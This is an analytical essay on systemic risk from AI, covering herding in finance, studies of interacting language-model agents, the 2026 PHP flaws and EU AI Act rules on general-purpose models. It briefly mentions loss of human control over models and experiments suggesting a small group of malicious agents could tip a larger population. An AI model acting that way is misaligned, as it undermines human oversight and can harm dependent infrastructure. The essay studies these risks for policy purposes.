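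The psychological part of this account rests on experiments with individuals, while the market part is a reasonable inference, since bank runs work in much the same way. People who stop trusting the tool may also have lost the skills to work without it. In the volume by Ammon and colleagues, Isabella Hermann and Günter Stock describe how pilots' navigation and fault-finding skills can fade as automation increases, although pilots must take over when it fails.

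Speed could make all of this worse. Fast automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" in American stock futures on 6 May 2010. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, such crashes have so far done limited damage because prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. But they fear that AI could bring the same speed to slower parts of the financial system.

Cecchetti and colleagues attribute the danger to how firms and societies choose to use AI rather than to anything inherent in the technology. They conclude, with reservations, that regulators' existing tools, such as capital requirements and automatic halts to trading, could manage systemic risks from AI with some refinements. In finance, then, they see AI largely as an amplifier of familiar risks. They also list two possibilities that would be harder to manage with existing tools, that people lose control of AI or become unable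 to work without it, but they treat both as potential developments.

### When AI agents interact

So far the danger has come from many people using the same model. It could also come from interactions between AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin study harm that no single agent intends or causes alone.

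The paper's main scenario is an electricity grid. Agents in each home run the heating, the washing machine and the battery, and sell surplus solar power. Another agent bundles the homes into a "virtual power plant" and trades on their behalf. More agents forecast demand, prevent overloads and trade across borders. If many of them respond to the same price signal, they may all buy or sell at once, and the resulting swing in price can set off another round. This would cost money in a stock market, but according to the paper it could cause blackouts in a grid.

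A second scenario is set in the welfare system, where agents might act for both authorities and citizens. An early mistake about one person could pass from agent to agent, with each treating the others' assessments as evidence. This could produce a ranking of citizens that nobody designed and that is hard to contest. Fairness would erode slowly, without any crash, and the damage would be easy to overlook.

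Both scenarios are plausible, but neither is a forecast. Darius and colleagues assume that agents operate at levels of the grid where, by their own account, control now relies mainly on human operators. The likelihood of harm depends on how much authority grid companies and welfare offices actually give agents, and on what limits they set.

Experiments reviewed in the same paper offer firmer evidence, though from artificial settings. In one, Ashery and colleagues had a population of agents, all copies of one language model, play a game in which they developed shared names for things. When the minority using a rival name reached a critical size, the whole population switched to it. This is a tipping point, and it suggests that a small group of malicious agents could steer a much larger one. But the agents were only changing a name, and no vital system was at stake. A population of different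 models with human supervisors might respond differently.

Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared resource over repeated rounds. Only the most advanced models had any success at preserving it, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. The tested models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. Erisken and colleagues found that they could not predict how a group of models would behave by adding up the results for each model alone, so a regulator who tests models one at a time may not learn how they behave together.

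Reducing connections between AI agents does not always make a system safer. Altmann and colleagues placed agents in two rooms joined by a narrow passage. The agents could not communicate, and they often blocked each other. A grid company that cut its agents off from one another to prevent herding might therefore get congestion instead.

Kolt and colleagues identify another kind of sudden change, in which a model gains new abilities as developers increase its size or computing power. They compare this to water freezing. The analogy helps explain why developers may fail to foresee what a model can do. But a tipping point in Renn's sense is a change in a system on which society depends, not in a product such as a model. A jump in a model's ability might lead to such a change, for example if attackers suddenly gain a tool that defenders can't match, but showing this requires a further argument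 about how people would use the ability.

### Two events of 2026

Applying Renn's features to two recent events gives a mixed result. The application is not Renn's own analysis.

AI data centres need huge amounts of the memory that phones and computers also use. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and firm orders for AI now take about half of available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). For 2026, IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by about 29% and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, and it expects shipments to fall again in 2027. It expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

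This is clearly a spillover, since spending in one industry has raised prices in another. It could go further, because people who can't afford a phone may also lose access to banking or public services. The other features fit less well. The chain of causes is short and consists of ordinary competition for a scarce product. IDC can forecast next year's shipments of cheap phones, whereas analysts could not make a useful numerical forecast for a financial system on the edge of collapse. No one has shown a tipping point either. One might exist if makers of cheap phones left the market permanently, so that low prices did not return when memory became plentiful, but a price rise alone is not evidence of that.

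The shortage also doesn't threaten the phone network's ability to function, so it doesn't meet Renn's broad definition of systemic risk. AI contributes to the shortage only as a large customer, and any other industry that bought half the world's memory would have had a similar effect.

The PHP flaws fit better because an estimated 70% of websites use PHP, so one mistake in its code exposed organisations with nothing else in common. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, but news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites could be repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers,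 but it had no reports of mass exploitation by then (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

Interconnection was therefore strong, and the disruption reached both a broadcaster and an encyclopedia. A small flaw could also have had a disproportionately large effect. It is harder to judge whether the web came near a tipping point. An attack that spread between servers on its own would have a threshold, as an epidemic does. If each infected server could reach five others that run PHP, for instance, the attack would keep growing as long as more than one in five remained unrepaired. The reports don't establish that these flaws allowed such an attack. Late attention, another of Renn's features of systemic risk, doesn't apply here because operators acted before any mass attack.

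The weakness lay in software that most websites already depended on, so AI did not create it. But AI shortened the time people had to deal with it, because the same kind of tool that helped researchers find the flaws could help attackers exploit them. AI may also have reduced the risk, if criminals would otherwise have found the flaws first and kept them secret. Future audits could raise or lower the risk, depending on how quickly maintainers can write a fix and the owners of millions of websites can install it.

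## Whether the risk lies in the model or in its connections

The PHP flaws were dangerous partly because AI models had become good at finding them, and partly because so many websites ran the same code. The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk deal with the models. Renn's concept, like the work of several critics of the Act, puts more weight on the connections. Each approach covers serious dangers that the other misses.

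### The case for regulating the most capable models

The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3 as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models either reach so many people or could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the "value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model to the firms that build products on it.

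Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. But *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If these took another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the model would cross the line.

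The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's guidance lists the number of users and access to tools among the criteria, so a model's reach can also count under the Act.

*Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

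This approach's main strength is that it gives a known company duties before anyone is hurt. The company that trains a model can often correct a defect for everyone who builds on it, whereas nobody has that power over a network of banks, employers and software suppliers. A numerical threshold also leaves lawyers less to argue about than Renn's broad definition, which has unclear boundaries. Enforcement may still be thin, since the evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

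The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers can meet their duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety and security chapter. Signing the code doesn't prove compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only formal technical standards can create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

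CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, estimates the danger and compares it with criteria set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and assesses it again.

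The chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them, but it asks providers to consider, as far as they can foresee it, other software that the model may be built into. The Act's preamble also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city. EU law therefore recognises cascades, but it expects the model's provider to foresee them.

The Code is also clearer than Renn's group about who is accountable for a failure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that it works.

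The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's updated text of Article 51 keeps the threshold. One amendment extends central oversight beyond the model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the same provider made both the system and its underlying model. The amendment doesn't cover a bank that builds its own system on another company's model.

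### The case for looking at connections

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act's definition is too narrow. In finance, they point out, researchers have long looked for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, not in the properties of each one. They distinguish four levels at which AI can create it:

- *Single model.* Many organisations depend on one model, so the same bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation.
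- *Multiple models.* Different models fail together, for instance because their developers used similar data.
- *Model and platform.* A social network spreads what a model produces. The paper's example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X.
- *Model and institution.* A public body or bank builds AI into its decisions. A police force might send patrols wherever its past, biased records point, and so entrench the bias.

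The paper draws only partly on Renn. Hacker and colleagues derive their criteria from seven definitions, including one by Renn and six co-authors that stresses complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and effects beyond the system of origin. The criteria are the scale of the harm, harm to society beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility and complexity. Hacker and colleagues also cite Renn's work with Lucas on how small disturbances can cascade, but they take most of their history from finance and devised the four levels themselves.

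Hacker and colleagues' main legal criticism concerns the word "specific". If it means a type of harm that only the most advanced models can cause, it excludes almost everything, because older models can also help with hacking or disinformation. If it means any harm from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, it includes discrimination and false information from many models. They would prefer this wider meaning but conclude that the Code and the Commission's guidelines rule it out. In their view, the law covers a risk only if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others.

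This has the odd result that a grave risk shared equally by all models would not be systemic. A model could also lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though people use it in the same way and it is just as dangerous.

They also criticise the Code for leaving discrimination and environmental damage off its list of four risks. Providers may still have to consider them under the general search for risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced providers must address. It is unclear how much work providers will put into risks outside the list.

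The paper's most useful proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule that determines who has duties. Lawmakers could accept that ordinary models can create systemic risks and still impose the most expensive duties only on the largest providers. That would keep a clear threshold without implying that everything below it is harmless. But someone would still have to take responsibility for the risks below the threshold.

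### What a count of papers can show

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the Act's definition and reviewed which large-scale risks academics write about. Their search of three databases found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and a closer check left 86. The team then conducted a rapid review of these and identified 13 categories of risk, ranging from loss of control to harm to animals, and 50 sources.

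Many of the sources concern connections, such as dependence on a few providers, the dominance of particular models, and faults that spread through networks. The team concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, as climate change does. This fits badly with a definition based on the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is partly because the search included broader terms such as "structural harm" and "societal impact".

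A review like this can show regulators risks they may have overlooked, but not which risks are likely. Uuk and colleagues say they do not judge whether any of them are plausible, and a worry may appear in many papers because scholars cite one another. The total of 50 also depends on how finely the team divided the sources of risk. For example, the team counted AI's ability to persuade separately from the widespread use of persuasion tools. The review also isn't fully independent support for Hacker's group, since Kasirzadeh co-wrote both papers.

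### Ordinary models that fail together

Suppose hundreds of employers and lenders use modest models from different suppliers. The models were trained on similar records, so they tend to turn down the same people. If 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects one applicant in five, there are 100,000 wrongful rejections in total. If the models err independently, about 32 people are rejected by all five employers (100,000 × 0.2⁵). If the models make identical errors, the number is 20,000. Those people may then struggle to get a loan because they have no job, and future models may learn from their poor records.

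The Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't cover this case, because none of the models matches the most advanced ones and each has too few users for the Commission to designate it on that basis. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination by the most advanced models can qualify because more people use and trust them, but this argument doesn't extend to ordinary models. They also describe the evidence on bias and model size as mixed.

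The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems offer some protection in hiring and credit scoring, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, and they focus on each system separately. Five systems could each have a tolerable error rate and still all reject the same people. The 2026 amendments let more firms process sensitive personal data to check for bias, but they don't require firms to check.

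Renn's broad definition could cover the case, because the harm spreads between sectors and no single employer can see the pattern. But the harm would have to grow large enough to threaten the labour or credit market's ability to function. Wrongly excluding 20,000 people is a serious injustice, but a large economy would keep working. The case also has no obvious tipping point, so it fits Renn's stricter definition poorly.

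### One powerful model and one attacker

Suppose one person uses a leading model to plan an attack that kills thousands. The Act is designed to cover this kind of attack, since the Code lists chemical and biological threats and cyberattacks. If an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times with help from older models and 20 times in 1,000 with help from the newest, that difference makes the risk specific to the most advanced models.

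If every model offered the same help a year later, the risk would no longer be specific in this sense, even though more people could attempt an attack. Providers that had signed the Code would still have to assess it, because the Code lists it by name. The requirement that a risk can spread along the value chain also fits this risk poorly, since an attacker may need only the model.

Under Renn's definition, whether an attack is a systemic risk depends on whether its damage spreads to other systems. A poison released in a stadium could kill many people, but most of the damage might stay there, so it would not clearly be a systemic risk. A contagious virus would fill hospitals, close schools and disrupt trade, so it would be systemic whether or not the attacker had used AI. Renn's concept therefore describes the consequences well, but it doesn't single out the model's provider, who may have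 had the best chance to stop the attack.

### What would settle the disagreement

Whether the risk lies in the model or in its connections is partly a question of fact and partly a question of what "systemic" ought to mean, which data cannot settle. Researchers could investigate the factual part by studying the same model in different settings, and different models in the same setting. If harm depends mostly on capability, the Act has the right target. If it depends mostly on how many organisations use similar models and how closely their decisions are linked, regulators should pay more attention to connections. Incident reports under Article 55 will help only a little, because the article binds only providers of models with systemic risk.

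Regulators must also decide how much to spend on testing models and how much on monitoring networks. They could review past incidents and estimate how many a test before release would have caught. Erisken and colleagues found that tests of single models failed to predict how groups behaved, which favours monitoring. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Three stood out: sharing incident reports and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. This suggests that experts want both approaches, but the survey recorded their opinions and did not test whether the measures work.

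Monitoring also requires someone who can observe many firms at once. Bank supervisors can do this to some extent, and the Systemic Risk Board's advisers thought existing financial tools could work with refinements, but hiring has no equivalent supervisor.

Who should decide how much risk is acceptable is mainly a question of values. Under the Code, providers propose and justify their own criteria, and the AI Office reviews whether they comply with the law. The Code encourages providers to consult experts and lay people about a model's effects, but Renn's group would go further and give the public a share in the decision. Evidence could show whether citizens' deliberation is fast enough and leads to safer choices, but not whether a company has the right to accept a risk on behalf of the people who would suffer the harm. Citizens might also have to judge a model without seeing all the evidence,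 because Article 55 protects trade secrets.

### Limit the models or prepare society

Current debates about AI policy that do not respond to Renn are divided in the same way. OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit.

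Like the Act, this proposal locates the danger in the most capable models. It could help against the lone attacker if the limits reflect a model's ability to cause harm. It would do nothing about the hiring models, which fall far below any such limit.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan instead emphasise society. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the hiring case, resilience might mean a quick appeal to a human recruiter. Against a biological attack, it might mean better disease surveillance and spare hospital beds, which would save lives but might not prevent the first deaths.

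A government could support both proposals, but they would conflict if defenders needed models withheld under a limit, for example to find the next flaw in PHP before criminals do.
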